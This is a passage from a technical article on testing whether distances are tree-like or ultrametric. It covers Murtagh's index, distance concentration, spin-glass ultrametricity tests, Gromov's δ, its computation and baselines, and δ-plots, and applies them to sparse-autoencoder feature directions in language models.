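where $a \ge b \ge c$ are the sides of each triangle. $U$ is 0 for an ultrametric and can't exceed 0.5, because the triangle inequality keeps $b$ at or above half of $a$. $E$ is 0 only if all the distances are equal. The square has $U = 0.29$. This score treats a 5% gap the same way in any shape of triangle and doesn't need a tolerance. But a low average can hide a few badly failing triples, so it is worth looking at the distribution too.

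None of these scores is informative if a method forces the distances to be ultrametric. For example, the network in *v-PuNNs* (N'guessan, 2025) assigns each item a p-adic integer, a kind of number whose digits give a path down a tree. The paper reports zero triangle violations, but distances between any p-adic integers satisfy the ultrametric inequality.

### Why random directions pass

Distances between random points in a high-dimensional space are nearly equal, which is called distance concentration. Suppose every coordinate of every point is an independent draw with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two points is then a sum of $n$ independent terms, one per coordinate, whose average converges to $2\sigma^2$ by the law of large numbers. Zubarev proves that the distance divided by $\sqrt n$ therefore converges to $\sqrt 2\,\sigma$ for every pair. For Gaussian draws,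 the relative standard deviation of the distances is about $1/\sqrt{2n}$, which is 16% in 20 dimensions, 5% in 200, 1.6% in 2,000 and 0.5% in 20,000.

Points at nearly equal distances form nearly equilateral triangles, which satisfy the ultrametric inequality. To measure this effect, Murtagh generated 100 unstructured points with independent Gaussian coordinates and computed $\alpha$ from 300 sampled triangles. In a second experiment, he generated two clusters of 100 points each, with means 0 and 10 on every coordinate and standard deviation 1. The table gives the share of triangles that passed, split into isosceles triangles with a short base and equilateral triangles. Because of rounding, the two parts don't always add up to the total.

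| Dimensions | No structure: isosceles | No structure: equilateral | No structure: α | Two clusters: isosceles | Two clusters: equilateral | Two clusters: α |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.08 |
| 200 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| 2,000 | 0.04 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 20,000 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.96 |

For points without any structure, $\alpha$ rises from 0.13 to 0.98 as dimensions are added. This happens because the tolerance is fixed at 2%, while the distances vary by far more than that in 20 dimensions and by far less in 20,000. Points with uniform coordinates, and random corners of a hypercube, give almost the same scores (0.84 and 0.87 in 2,000 dimensions). Murtagh's *Hilbert Space Becomes Ultrametric in the High Dimensional Limit* extends the simulations to 200,000 dimensions, but the scores stay between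 0.96 and 0.97 instead of reaching 1. The sampling may explain the shortfall, since about 3% of triples drawn with replacement from 100 points contain the same point twice.

The two-cluster data scored lower than the unstructured data in every row, even though only the two-cluster data has any grouping. The clusters are about seven times as far apart as the points within them, so triangles that span both clusters are narrow, and the angle tolerance $\alpha$ allows narrow triangles very little noise. An analyst who compared only the totals would conclude that the unstructured data is more hierarchical.

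The isosceles column does distinguish the two datasets. In 20,000 dimensions it is 0.74 for the clusters and 0 for the unstructured points. About a quarter of triples drawn from two equal clusters lie within one cluster and are equilateral, while the rest have two points in one cluster and one in the other and are isosceles. The measured shares, 0.22 equilateral and 0.74 isosceles, are close to these proportions. But the two clusters are flat, with no further grouping above them, so a high isosceles share isn't enough to show that a hierarchy has several levels.

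A third simulation in the same paper shows how $\alpha$ behaves when the clusters don't nest. Murtagh placed four clusters of 50 points at means 0, 3, 5 and 8 on every coordinate, with standard deviations 1, 2, 1 and 3. The index rose from 0.05 in 20 dimensions to 0.58 in 20,000 and 0.66 in 200,000. He attributes the slow growth to clusters that are less clearly separated. But Zubarev's formula for the limiting distance between points from two clusters,

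$$\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 + (m_a - m_b)^2},$$

implies that the score should level off at about 0.62. Every triple with at least two points in one cluster passes in the limit. Every triple from three different clusters, which make up 38% of the total, fails, because the four cluster centres lie on a straight line. So data whose groups follow a line instead of a tree can still have 62% of its triples pass.

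In 2016, Bradley proved the observation about random points. With a fixed number of points, three indices converge to 1 as the dimension grows: a strict version of Murtagh's index, one derived from the subdominant ultrametric, and one based on topology. The theorem covers uniform and normal samples, random binary strings and very general distributions, but it depends on the points being sparse. If the data includes every corner of the hypercube, so that the number of points doubles with each added dimension, all three indices tend to 0.

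Language models have more than enough dimensions for this effect to matter. Activations in Gemma 2 2B have 2,304 coordinates, so the distances between random unit vectors have a relative standard deviation of $1/(2\sqrt n)$, or about 1%. Roughly nine in ten triples of random decoder directions would therefore pass Murtagh's test, and Zubarev's $U$ would be about 0.009, which looks like near-perfect agreement with a tree.

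Hidden states may concentrate much less than their number of coordinates suggests. If the variance along the $j$-th principal component is $\lambda_j$, then for Gaussian data the effective number of dimensions is $(\sum\lambda_j)^2 / \sum\lambda_j^2$, which can be far below $n$ when a few directions dominate. Murtagh's *Ultrametricity in Data* discusses the estimate $\mu^2/(2\sigma^2)$, which needs only the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ of the distances. The two quantities agree for Gaussian data. Hidden states with 4,000 coordinates and an effective dimension of 200 would therefore have a chance score of about 0.36, while the model's decoder directions would have a chance score above 0.9 if they were spread evenly.

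### Is an equilateral set a hierarchy?

Murtagh concludes from these results that very high-dimensional spaces have a simple, hierarchical structure. He acknowledges that all triangles are equilateral in the limiting case, which he calls a "trivial" ultrametric, but he considers it worth studying. One reason is that a tree allows fast searches for nearest neighbours. Another is that real data often has clusters, and as the dimension grows, the distances within and between clusters become sharper and the clusters become easier to identify.

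The second reason is sound, and Zubarev's construction supports it. He draws three random centres, then three points around each centre, giving every coordinate variance 1 at both steps. In 10,000 dimensions, points from the same centre are about 1.41 apart (after dividing by $\sqrt n$) and points from different centres about 2.00 apart, with errors of at most a few hundredths. A third step adds a third distance of about 2.45. High dimension reduces the noise around the levels in the data without erasing them. $U$ was already low for a three-step tree of 27 points in about 15 dimensions.

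However, an equilateral set has no levels to sharpen. The tree that fits it is a star, and any relabelling of the leaves fits equally well. Statisticians describe the same limit as a regular simplex, whose corners are interchangeable, so we can't infer from it that biology is nearer to physics than to tennis. If a hierarchy means that some features are grouped more closely than others, an equilateral set is evidence against one.

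Murtagh's experiment with Fisher's iris data, which has four measurements on each of 150 flowers, shows that the total score can mean little. The raw measurements scored 0.017, far below the score of random points in 20 dimensions, although the flowers come from three species. Murtagh then replaced each measurement with a string of zeros and a single 1 marking its rank, giving 123 binary coordinates in place of four numbers. The score rose to 0.948. He concludes that careful coding can make data more inherently hierarchical. A simpler explanation is that the new coding records only whether two flowers have the same value for each measurement, so only five distances are possible and equal distances are common. The recoding discarded how much the flowers differ and added no information about how they are grouped.

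Physicists ran into the same problem with spin glasses, magnets whose disordered interactions let them settle into many different low-energy states. *State Hierarchy Induced by Correlated Spin Domains in short range spin glasses* points out that a hot spin glass, whose states are essentially random, also appears ultrametric, because the distances between its states all converge to one half as the system grows. Passing the test therefore could not show that cold spin glasses have a hierarchy.

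### Separating levels from equal distances

The simplest fix is to report equilateral triangles separately, as Murtagh's tables do. *Ultrametric organization of energy landscapes on random Erdős–Rényi graphs* (2026) sorts all triples into three classes. A triple is trivially ultrametric if its three distances are approximately equal, nontrivially ultrametric if the two largest are approximately equal and the third is substantially smaller, and non-ultrametric otherwise. Only the share of nontrivially ultrametric triples is evidence of grouping. *Kinetic metric for basins of attraction of RNA secondary structures* (2026) makes the definitions precise with two accuracy thresholds.

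For decoder directions, the thresholds should depend on the noise. In a space where random distances vary by 1%, it would be reasonable to count the two longest sides as equal if they are within 3% of each other, and to require the base to be at least 5% shorter. Full absorption would then be easy to detect, because it puts siblings 29% closer together than unrelated features. The "a" prefixes in Peng and colleagues' dictionary of 32,768 features, which are typically 7% closer, would barely pass. A triangle of two siblings absorbed as weakly as those in the "short" example and an unrelated feature would count as equilateral, whether or not the model nests the siblings.

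Chance also produces some nontrivial triangles. In Murtagh's unstructured data, the isosceles share was 0.12 in 20 dimensions, 0.23 in 200 and 0.04 in 2,000, so a measured share needs a baseline from structureless data of the same effective dimension. The share also depends on the number of clusters. With two equal flat clusters, about 75% of triples have a short base, but with ten large ones only 27% do, because most triples come from three different clusters.

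*Ultrametricity of Energy Minimum Configurations of RNA Secondary Structures* (2026) describes a criterion due to Higgs that uses the distances themselves as a baseline. It compares the average gap between the two longest sides of the real triangles, $s$, with the same average over artificial triangles, $s_{unc}$. Each artificial triangle consists of three distances drawn at random from the table, kept only if they satisfy the triangle inequality. A ratio $s/s_{unc}$ below 1 indicates ultrametricity. Random unit vectors have a ratio near 1, so distance concentration alone doesn't make them look ultrametric. But the threshold is too lenient for vectors of unequal length. A point far from the origin is farther than average from all the others, so distances that share a point are correlated. For a structureless Gaussian cloud, the correlation is about 0.25, which lowers the ratio to $\sqrt{0.75}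 \approx 0.87$. The paper's preferred method is to classify triangles directly.

### Dividing by the spread of distances

Hed, Young and Domany, in *Lack of Ultrametricity in the Low-Temperature phase of 3D Ising Spin Glasses*, measured violations by dividing the gap between the two longest sides by the shortest side. Katzgraber and Hartmann (2008), in *Ultrametricity and clustering of states in spin glasses*, changed the denominator to the width of the distribution of distances, $\rho(d)$:

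$$K_{\text{Hed}} = \frac{a-b}{c}, \qquad K_{\text{KH}} = \frac{a-b}{\rho(d)}.$$

They explain that the first version can only show that ultrametricity is absent, since random strings of bits also score well on it.

The change of denominator matters when distances concentrate. In a star with slight noise, the gap shrinks while the shortest side stays close to the average distance, so $K_{\text{Hed}}$ tends to 0. But the width of the distribution shrinks at the same rate as the gap, so $K_{\text{KH}}$, with the standard deviation as the width, stays near 0.85 for random unit vectors in any number of dimensions. When the data has real levels, the differences between levels keep the width large while the noise shrinks, so $K_{\text{KH}}$ falls towards 0.

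Suppose 100 decoder directions in 2,304 dimensions form 20 fully absorbed families of five. Only 4% of the pairs are siblings, but they are so much closer than the rest that they raise the standard deviation of the distances to about 0.08, compared with 0.015 for random directions. The average $K_{\text{KH}}$ then falls from about 0.85 to about 0.15. The mean violation $U$ would barely change, because most triples still contain three unrelated features.

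A low $K_{\text{KH}}$ still doesn't distinguish 20 flat families from families that belong to larger groups. To test for larger groups, the analyst can draw one feature from each of three different families and divide by the spread of between-family distances only. This score should return to about 0.85 if the families are flat clusters, and should be much lower if science and sport are separate branches with several families each.

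### Drawing triples from different branches

Spin-glass physicists also had to choose which triples to test. Parisi's theory predicts that the cold states of the Sherrington–Kirkpatrick (SK) model, an idealised spin glass in which all spins interact, form an ultrametric hierarchy. Physicists disagreed about whether the same holds in three dimensions when only neighbouring spins interact. Hed and colleagues warned that triples drawn at random can hide a hierarchy. At low temperature, most simulated states belong to the same group, so most triples form equilateral triangles, "conveying no information". Also, flipping every spin in a state gives another state with the same energy, so the states form two mirror-image trees, and triples that span both can violate the inequality even if each tree is perfectly ultrametric.

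They solved this by clustering the states first. For each simulated magnet they generated 500 states at low temperature, added their mirror images and applied average-linkage clustering, which produced a dendrogram with two identical halves. They kept one half and split it into its two main branches, $C_1$ (the larger) and $C_2$, then split $C_1$ into $C_{1a}$ and $C_{1b}$. Each triple had one state from $C_{1a}$, one from $C_{1b}$ and one from $C_2$. If the states really form this tree, the first two should be close together and equally far from the third.

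In the SK model, the average $K_{\text{Hed}}$ over these triples fell from 0.35 with 128 spins to 0.18 with 1,024. When Hed and colleagues did not keep to one half of the dendrogram, the averages were 0.41 and 0.35, so the hierarchy was much harder to see. In the three-dimensional model, the average was 0.58 with 125 spins and still 0.50 with 512. They concluded that the three-dimensional model is not ultrametric.

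Two nearly opposite decoder columns make a triple violate the ultrametric inequality, as the mirror-image states do, so no triple should include both. Most triples of features drawn at random come from three unrelated families and contain no information about nesting. The informative triples have two features from subgroups of the same branch and a third from another branch.

Choosing branches with a dendrogram is circular in the same way as selecting features by their decoder cosines. Katzgraber and Hartmann checked this by applying their whole procedure, clustering included, to random bit strings, and found no sign of ultrametricity. In the SK model, the distribution of $K_{\text{KH}}$ narrowed towards 0 as the system grew, but it did not at a temperature near the transition to the disordered phase. The check would be less reassuring with Hed's denominator in place of theirs, because random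 strings also score well with Hed's. For features, an analyst can avoid the circularity by taking the branches from the same outside list as the concepts.

In *Ultrametricity in the Edwards-Anderson Model*, Contucci and colleagues studied larger three-dimensional systems, with up to 20 spins per side, and found that violations of ultrametricity shrank as the system grew, contradicting Hed and colleagues. *Comment on "Ultrametricity in the Edwards-Anderson Model"* then ran the same tests on a two-dimensional version, which has no spin-glass phase at any temperature above zero. Contucci and colleagues had used certain relations as evidence of ultrametricity, and the two-dimensional model satisfied them about as well as the three-dimensional one.

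## Testing quadruples: the four-point condition and Gromov's δ

Distances on a perfect tree can violate the ultrametric inequality. They do when the set includes a parent with its children, and they can when the leaves lie at different depths. Every tree metric satisfies the four-point condition, so that condition suits dictionaries that include parent features and hierarchies that run deeper in some branches than in others.

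### Working through a quadruple

The four-point condition compares the three sums of distances obtained by splitting four features into two pairs. If these sums are $L \ge M \ge S$, a tree metric has $L = M$ for every quadruple.

In the example tree, the three ways of pairing up science, biology, physics and tennis give distance sums of 1 + 8, 1 + 8 and 7 + 2. All three sums are 9, so the quadruple passes the four-point condition, although science, biology and physics failed the test for triples.

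With the longer physics edge, the sums for the four leaves are 10, 20 and 20. The smallest sum comes from the split that groups biology with physics and tennis with cricket, as in the tree. In the other two splits, both paths cross the stretch between the science node and the sport node, so the length of that stretch is half the difference between $L$ and $S$, which is 5 (3 + 2). If all three sums are equal, there is no stretch and the four points form a star.

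In the square of crossed attributes, the sums are 2, 2 and 2.83, so $M$ and $S$ are equal and $L$ is larger.

### Gromov's δ

Measured distances almost never give $L = M$ exactly, so the analyst has to measure the gap. The mathematician Mikhail Gromov introduced the usual measure in 1987, while studying spaces with negative curvature. For one quadruple,

$$\delta = \frac{L - M}{2},$$

and the δ of a whole set is the largest value over all its quadruples. The square has δ = 0.41.

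Fournier, Ismail and Vigneron (2012), in *Computing the Gromov hyperbolicity of a discrete metric space*, also give an equivalent definition, which is the one most software uses. It starts from the Gromov product of two points $x$ and $y$, seen from a base point $r$:

$$(x|y)_r = \tfrac12\,[\,d(x,r) + d(y,r) - d(x,y)\,].$$

In a tree, the Gromov product of $x$ and $y$ at base point $r$ is the distance from $r$ to the point where the paths to $x$ and $y$ separate. With tennis as the base point in the tree with the longer physics edge, the product of biology and physics is (8 + 12 − 6)/2 = 7, the distance from tennis to the science node. The product of cricket with either biology or physics is 2, the distance from tennis to the sport node. In a tree, the two smaller of the three products are always equal (Sonthalia and Gilbert, 2020, *Tree! I am no Tree! I am a Low Dimensional Hyperbolic Embedding*).

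The two definitions agree because the difference between two products is half the difference between two of the sums:

$$(x|y)_r - (x|z)_r = \tfrac12\big(\,[d(x,z) + d(y,r)] - [d(x,y) + d(z,r)]\,\big).$$

The largest sum therefore goes with the smallest product, and δ is the gap between the two smaller products:

$$\delta = \max_{x,y,z,r}\big[\min\{(x|y)_r,\,(y|z)_r\} - (x|z)_r\big].$$

Seen from one corner of the square, the products are 0.71, 0.71 and 0.29, which again gives 0.41.

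In a tree metric, the two smaller products are equal, just as the two larger distances in any triple are equal in an ultrametric. Subtracting every product from a large constant therefore turns a tree metric into an ultrametric on the remaining points, so the scores for triples apply even when the leaves are at different depths.

### What a small δ guarantees

Gromov proved that a set with a small δ is close to a tree. Houedry, Martin-Baillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Arbitrary and Tree Metrics via Differentiable Gromov Hyperbolicity*, restate the theorem for $n$ points. For any base point there is a tree that preserves every distance to that point exactly and satisfies

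$$d(x,y) - 2\delta\log_2(n-2) \;\le\; d_T(x,y) \;\le\; d(x,y)$$

for every other pair. The tree never lengthens a distance, and it shortens none by more than $2\delta\log_2(n-2)$.

The logarithm makes this guarantee weak for a dictionary. With 4,096 features, the allowed error is about 24δ. Unrelated unit-length columns are 1.41 apart, so once δ exceeds 0.06 the theorem allows a tree that puts two such columns at distance zero. Chen, Hu and colleagues make a similar point in *On the Hyperbolicity of Small-World and Tree-Like Random Graphs* about networks in which the longest path is only about $\log n$ steps. Houedry and colleagues cite a construction in hyperbolic space which shows that the bound is sharp for large $n$, so the logarithm isn't just an artefact of the proof.

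A large δ supports a firmer conclusion, that no tree fits the distances closely. If a tree matched every distance to within $\varepsilon$, each of the three sums would be within $2\varepsilon$ of its value in the tree. The two largest sums are equal in a tree, so $L - M$ would be at most $4\varepsilon$. Every tree must therefore get at least one distance wrong by δ/2 or more, which is 0.21 for the square. A star in which all four points are 1.21 apart achieves this error, as do a tree that pairs the items by size and one that pairs them by colour, so the distances give no reason to prefer any of the three.

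Because δ is a maximum, one quadruple among trillions that badly violates the four-point condition can determine its value. *Average Gromov hyperbolicity and the Parisi ansatz* (Chatterjee and Sloman, 2019) replaces the maximum with the average over randomly drawn quadruples, in work connected with the spin-glass hierarchy that Parisi predicted. According to *Hyperbolicity, slimness, and minsize, on average* (Gilbert and Yim, 2024), Chatterjee and Sloman's main result is that a tree can approximate a space with low distortion if the space's average δ is small.

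This guarantee can't cover every feature, because rare exceptions barely change the average. A single misplaced feature in a dictionary of 4,096 belongs to only 0.1% of the quadruples. Gilbert and Yim give a more extreme example, the random regular graph, a network with random links in which every node has the same number of links. Its worst-case δ grows with the logarithm of the number of nodes, as its diameter does, while its average δ grows more slowly than any function that tends to infinity. For real data it makes sense to report both the average, which describes typical quadruples, and the maximum, which shows whether any part of the set departs badly from a tree.

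### Computing δ for thousands of features

A dictionary with 4,096 features has about $1.2\times10^{13}$ quadruples. A program that tests a billion per second would need a little over three hours to check them all. The number grows with the fourth power of the dictionary's size, so 16,384 features would take about five weeks.

Fournier and colleagues found a faster exact method. Fix a base point $r$ and put the Gromov products into a matrix $A$, with $A_{ij} = (x_i|x_j)_r$. Then form the (max,min) product of $A$ with itself, which works like ordinary matrix multiplication except that the minimum replaces multiplication and the maximum replaces addition:

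$$(A \otimes A)_{ij} = \max_k \min\{A_{ik}, A_{kj}\}.$$

The largest entry of $(A\otimes A) - A$ is $\delta_r$, the largest δ among the quadruples that contain $r$. The exact δ is the largest $\delta_r$ over all base points. With the fastest known algorithm for the (max,min) product, one base point takes time proportional to $n^{2.69}$, and all of them together take time proportional to $n^{3.69}$. A simple implementation takes $n^3$ steps per base point, or about $7\times10^{10}$ for 4,096 features. Running it for every base point would be slower than checking each quadruple once, because it would process the same quadruple many times.

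Many papers therefore use a single base point. Fournier and colleagues state how much accuracy this costs:

$$\delta_r \le \delta \le 2\delta_r.$$

Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Image Embeddings*, brought the method into computer vision and wrote that δ does not depend on the base point. The bound guarantees this only when δ is zero. In the square, every corner gives the same value, but a fifth feature equally far from all four corners gives a different one. Every quadruple that includes it has $L - M = 0.41$, so $\delta_r = 0.21$, half the true value of 0.41. An analyst can narrow the range with little extra computation by trying several base points and keeping the largest $\delta_r$, since each one is a lower bound.

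The tree in Gromov's theorem gives an estimate of δ that takes even less computation. *Gromov's Approximating Tree and the All-Pairs Bottleneck Paths Problem* (2024) shows that the tree's distances can be computed in time proportional to $n^2$, the size of the distance table. Let $D$ be the largest amount by which this tree shortens a distance. Fournier and colleagues prove that δ lies between $D/(2\log_2 n)$ and $D$. With 4,096 features, these bounds differ by a factor of 24, so $D$ is useful mainly for ruling out a large δ.

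Houedry and colleagues describe a shortcut for graphs that examines only certain pairs of points that lie far apart. It is unlikely to save much computation on decoder directions, because nearly all of them are about equally far apart.

For larger sets, researchers draw random samples. *Hyperbolic VAE via Latent Gaussian Distributions* (2022) follows the usual procedure of drawing 1,000 points, picking one at random as the base point, computing $\delta_r$, and averaging over ten repeats. A sample can miss the worst quadruple, so its maximum is usually too low. Houedry and colleagues illustrate this with a large tree with four extra points attached far from the main structure. Those four points determine δ, but a small random sample will rarely contain all of them. A random sample of 1,000 features from a dictionary of 4,096 contains any particular four only 0.35% of the time, and ten such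 samples have about a 3.5% chance of including them at least once.

Averaging over repeated samples lowers the estimate further, because the best available lower bound is the largest value across all the samples. Houedry and colleagues instead combine their samples with a smooth approximation of the maximum. They report that this works well on a range of graphs and prove that it approaches the true δ when the distances are independent. Distances between vectors aren't fully independent, since each vector is used to compute many of them.

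The maximum also grows with sample size, so results are comparable only at equal sizes. Khrulkov and colleagues used samples of 1,000, *Lorentz Framework for Semantic Segmentation* (2026) used batches of 1,024, and *Geometry-aware Distance Measure for Diverse Hierarchical Structures in Hyperbolic Spaces* (2025) reports subsamples of 20,000.

The average δ doesn't have this problem, because the mean over randomly drawn quadruples is an unbiased estimate at any sample size. The blog post *Computing Gromov Hyperbolicity* (lars76, 2020) uses 50,000 quadruples and returns both the maximum and the mean δ. For directions without structure, 50,000 quadruples are enough to estimate the mean to within about 1%. The program must sort each quadruple's three sums before subtracting, or positive and negative differences cancel and the mean comes out near zero, falsely suggesting a perfect tree.

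### Dividing by the diameter

δ has the same units as the distances, so doubling every vector doubles it. Khrulkov and colleagues removed the scale by dividing by the diameter, which is the largest distance in the set:

$$\delta_{rel} = \frac{2\delta}{\operatorname{diam}}.$$

Some papers omit the factor of 2 and report δ/diameter. The same vectors then score 0.1 instead of 0.2, and a reader who misses the difference would think they are twice as tree-like.

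The factor of 2 makes the scale run from 0 to 1 for distances in general. Let $p$ and $q$ be the two distances in the largest sum, with $p \ge q$. The other four distances form two routes between the ends of $p$, one through each remaining point. By the triangle inequality each route is at least as long as $p$, so $M + S \ge 2p$ and therefore $M \ge p$. Then $2\delta = p + q - M \le q$, which is at most the diameter. Four points around a ring, with distances counted in steps, reach this limit. Their sums are 2, 2 and 4, so δ is 1 and the diameter is 2. Chen and colleagues note that large rings and grids also have a δ of roughly half their diameter.

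The relative δ is fragile because it is divided by a single distance, the diameter. Suppose a dictionary contains one pair of nearly opposite columns about 2 apart, while no other pair is much more than 1.41 apart. Removing one column of that pair raises the relative δ by about 40%, unless the pair belongs to the quadruple that determines δ. Among hidden states, one unusually long vector can have a larger effect. The remedy is to report δ alongside the diameter and the mean distance, or to repeat the calculation without the most distant points.

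### The ceiling for Euclidean distances

Straight-line distances between vectors can't reach 1 on this scale. The limit follows from Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points in Euclidean space. It states that the product of one pair of opposite distances is never more than the sum of the products of the other two pairs. Write the middle sum as $M = a + c$ and the smallest as $S = b + e$. Then

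$$pq \;\le\; ac + be \;\le\; \frac{M^2}{4} + \frac{S^2}{4} \;\le\; \frac{M^2}{2},$$

where the second step uses the fact that two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. So $M \ge \sqrt{2pq}$. We also know that $M \ge p$, and combining the two gives

$$2\delta \;\le\; p + q - \max\{p,\ \sqrt{2pq}\}.$$

If $q$ is at most half of $p$, the right-hand side is $q$, which is no more than $0.5p$. If $q$ lies between $p/2$ and $p$, the right-hand side is $p + q - \sqrt{2pq}$. This is a convex function of $q$, so its largest value is at one end of the range. At $q = p/2$ it equals $0.5p$, and at $q = p$ it equals $(2-\sqrt2)\,p$. Since $p$ is at most the diameter,

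$$\frac{2\delta}{\operatorname{diam}} \;\le\; 2 - \sqrt2 \approx 0.586.$$

The square attains this limit, with 2δ = 0.83 and a diameter of 1.41. Without the factor 2, the ceiling is 0.293.

A reported value above 0.586 therefore means that the distances were not Euclidean or the calculation was wrong. One possible mistake is subtracting the smallest sum, instead of the middle one, from the largest. Two tight, well-separated pairs would then score close to 2 instead of near 0.

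For squared Euclidean distances the ceiling is 1, because the sum of the squares of a quadrilateral's diagonals is never more than the sum of the squares of its four sides. That gives $L \le M + S \le 2M$, so $L - M$ is at most $L/2$, which is at most the largest squared distance. The square also reaches this ceiling, with sums of 2, 2 and 4. Cosine distance between unit vectors is half the squared Euclidean distance, so its ceiling is also 1. If the distance is the angle between vectors, four equally spaced points on a circle around the origin score 1. Khrulkov and colleagues estimated 0.97 for points sampled from a sphere, with distances measured along the surface.

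Khrulkov and colleagues used Euclidean distances between image features and judged the features strongly hyperbolic because their scores, between 0.17 and 0.26, were much nearer to 0 than to 1. However, these scores are 29% to 44% of the true maximum. *EEG-Based Multimodal Learning via Hyperbolic Mixture-of-Curvature Experts* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) still gives the range as 0 to 1 and treats values near zero as a sign of strong hierarchy.

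### What random directions score

Distance concentration lowers δ, just as it makes the triple scores look better than they should. Random unit vectors in 768 dimensions are about 1.41 apart, with a standard deviation of about 0.026. Each of the three sums adds two nearly independent distances, so its standard deviation is 0.036. For three independent draws from a normal distribution, the gap between the largest and the middle one averages 0.85 standard deviations, which gives an average 2δ of 0.031. Dividing by the diameter, which is about 1.5 for a large set of such vectors, gives an average relative δ of about 0.02, even though the vectors have no hierarchy. This value falls as one over the square root of the dimension, so it is about 0.012 for random vectors in 2,304 dimensions, the size of Gemma 2 2B's activations.

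Gilbert and Yim study the limiting case by drawing points from a Gaussian distribution scaled so that typical distances approach $\sqrt2$ as the dimension increases. They show that δ for such points tends to 0, and warn that an analyst who computed a small value from such data might wrongly conclude that the points came from a hyperbolic space. Their proof for random regular graphs relies almost entirely on the narrow spread of the distances, and they stress that it barely uses the arrangement of the points. A low average δ can therefore simply reflect nearly equal distances.

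Gilbert and Yim also show that the straight lines between such points do not resemble a tree. In a tree, the paths joining any three points all pass through one common point. The straight lines between three random vectors form an equilateral triangle, and the midpoints of its sides remain about 0.71 apart however high the dimension. The four-point condition does not detect this because it uses only the distances between the points. But a thin-triangle test would not help with decoder directions, because a dictionary has no features along the straight lines between its columns. Even a set of vectors at exact tree distances would fail the test, because triangles with straight sides in Euclidean space are fat unless their corners nearly line up.

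The worst-case δ of random vectors is much larger than the average. A set of 1,000 vectors has $4\times10^{10}$ quadruples, and a few resemble a square by chance. A rough extreme-value calculation for 768 dimensions suggests that the worst quadruple has two opposite pairs about 1.50 apart and four other pairs about 1.37 apart. That gives a 2δ of 0.26 and, with a diameter of about 1.53, a relative δ of roughly 0.17. A single random base point allows fewer quadruples, and the same calculation gives about 0.15.

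These two baselines differ by nearly a factor of ten, so an analyst has to compare an average with the baseline for averages and a maximum with the baseline for maximums. In 768 dimensions, an average relative δ of 0.1 would be far above chance, which means less tree-like than random vectors, while a maximum of 0.1 over 1,000 points would be well below chance. The image features with the lowest score in Khrulkov and colleagues' study, at 0.17, are close to what random vectors in 768 dimensions would get with the same procedure. If those features have a lower effective dimension, their chance score would be higher.

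Points from a hyperbolic space don't necessarily score lower than random directions in a few hundred dimensions. Khrulkov and colleagues tested their recipe on samples from the Poincaré disk, a standard model of hyperbolic space in which distances grow rapidly towards the edge. In theory the whole disk has a relative δ of 0, because its diameter is infinite. The samples had finite diameters and scored 0.18, with a standard deviation of 0.08. A random tree scored 0.0. So the recipe can recognise an exact tree, but a score near 0.18 could come from either a hyperbolic disk or random directions.

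Tight clusters can also lower the average δ, even if the clusters themselves aren't arranged hierarchically. Gilbert and Yim consider a space whose points all lie at one of three locations. Any four draws must repeat a location, so δ is 0 wherever the three are placed. Three clusters of near-duplicate features would likewise have an average δ close to 0. With ten equal clusters, only about half of the quadruples come from four different clusters, so the average δ is roughly half of what it would be over those quadruples alone.

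### Dividing by the spread of the sums

Biologists who reconstruct evolutionary trees met a version of this problem. They needed to know whether distances between DNA sequences supported a branching tree or only looked compatible with one because no branch was long enough to measure. In 2002, Holland and colleagues proposed the δ-plot, which compares the gap between the two largest sums with the full range of the three sums:

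$$\delta_q = \frac{L - M}{L - S}.$$

The analyst computes this ratio for many quadruples and plots a histogram. Unlike Gromov's δ, $\delta_q$ has no units and always lies between 0 and 1.

For the four leaves of the example tree with the longer physics edge, $\delta_q$ is 0/10 = 0. For the square it is 0.83/0.83 = 1, because the middle and smallest sums are equal. If all three sums are equal, the ratio is 0/0 and the quadruple gives no information about branching, so it is best to count such quadruples separately.

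For near-equidistant random vectors, $\delta_q$ averages about 0.5 in any dimension. The three sums are approximately independent draws from one normal distribution. Because that distribution is symmetric, reversing the sign of all three sums leaves their distribution unchanged. It also swaps the upper gap, $L - M$, with the lower gap, $M - S$, which turns $\delta_q$ into $1 - \delta_q$, so the average must be one half. The histogram of $\delta_q$ is nearly flat, with slightly more quadruples in the middle than at either end, and about 9% of quadruples fall below 0.1 by chance.

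Adding dimensions doesn't make random vectors score as more tree-like, because the ratio's numerator and denominator shrink together. Katzgraber and Hartmann's score for triples behaves similarly, since it divides by the width of the distribution of distances. But the denominator of $\delta_q$ comes from the same four points as its numerator, so a large gap or a pair of nearly opposite columns elsewhere in the data doesn't affect it.

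The choice of distance still matters. For the exact hierarchy of fish, animal, bird and owl, $\delta_q$ is 0.12 with plain distances and 0 with squared distances.

Crossed attributes can also score well if one is much stronger than the other. Suppose size separates the four coloured items by 1 and colour separates them by only 0.5, so that they form a rectangle. The sums are 1, 2 and 2.24, and $\delta_q$ falls from 1 to 0.19. If colour separates them by 0.25, $\delta_q$ is 0.04. The relative δ of the first rectangle is 0.21, in the middle of the range that Khrulkov and colleagues found for image features. Both scores show only that a tree that splits by size first is a fair approximation to the distances, not that colour is nested within size. Adding more colours, or a third attribute of similar strength, gives a crossed arrangement more chances to produce a square.

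The average of $\delta_q$ can hide a hierarchy as easily as the average over triples can. Take the earlier example of 100 decoder directions in 2,304 dimensions, forming 20 fully absorbed families of five. About 77% of the quadruples come from four different families, and those average 0.5, as random directions do. Another 22% contain one pair of siblings and two features from other families. Their three distance sums are about 2.41, 2.83 and 2.83, and noise separates the two largest by only about 0.017, so their average ratio is 0.04. The overall average is 0.40, which looks like a small improvement on chance, and the average δ would be almost the same as for random directions. The histogram of $\delta_q$ is much more informative, with a sharp spike near 0 on a flat background.

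Weak absorption leaves no such spike. Two siblings absorbed as weakly as in the "short" example are only about 0.01 closer than unrelated features. In 2,304 dimensions, the difference between two sums has noise of about 0.03, which hides that gap, so $\delta_q$ stays near 0.5. The test then can't distinguish a dictionary that lost the hierarchy from a network that never had one.

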